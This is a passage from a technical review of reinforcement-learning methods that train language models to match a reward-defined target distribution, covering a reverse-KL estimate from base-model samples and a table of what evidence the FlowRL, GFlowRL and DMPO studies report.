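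where $a$ is again the base model's accuracy on the problem. If the base model solves 25 out of 100 attempts, then $\log Z\approx6.6$ at $\beta=1/8$, with a standard error of about 0.17. Subtracting the policy's average log weight gives an estimate of its reverse KL. This would detect the 0.69 nats in the two-mode example, because the base model's attempts include the mode that the policy misses. It requires whole-response log-probabilities and a target with a fixed, unnormalised reward.

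### What each study measured

All three methods produce policies that can score any text, so their developers could also have run the constant-log-weight test on correct solutions from the base model. Other work reports more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues measured both KL divergences on their smaller models, and Azizi and colleagues recorded the effective sample size and the surviving parents when running Power-SMC on maths problems.

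In the table, "not reported" for GFlowRL refers to the main text and the appendices on theory, set-up and results.

| Evidence | Zhu and colleagues, FlowRL | Liu and colleagues, GFlowRL | Li and colleagues, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 7B and 32B | 7B to 235B | 7B |
| Accuracy or solution quality | Maths and code | Maths and code | Maths and optimisation |
| Success within $k$ attempts | Code, $k=16$ | Code, $k=16$ | Optimisation, $k$ up to 16 |
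| Diversity scored by a language model | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Entropy during training | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Comparison with a known target | KL contrast in a figure, method not described | Plots for a three-Gaussian mixture | Not reported |
| Distance between the language model and its full target | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Effective sample size for the full target | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
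| Log weights of texts from other sources | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Comparison with exact target samples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
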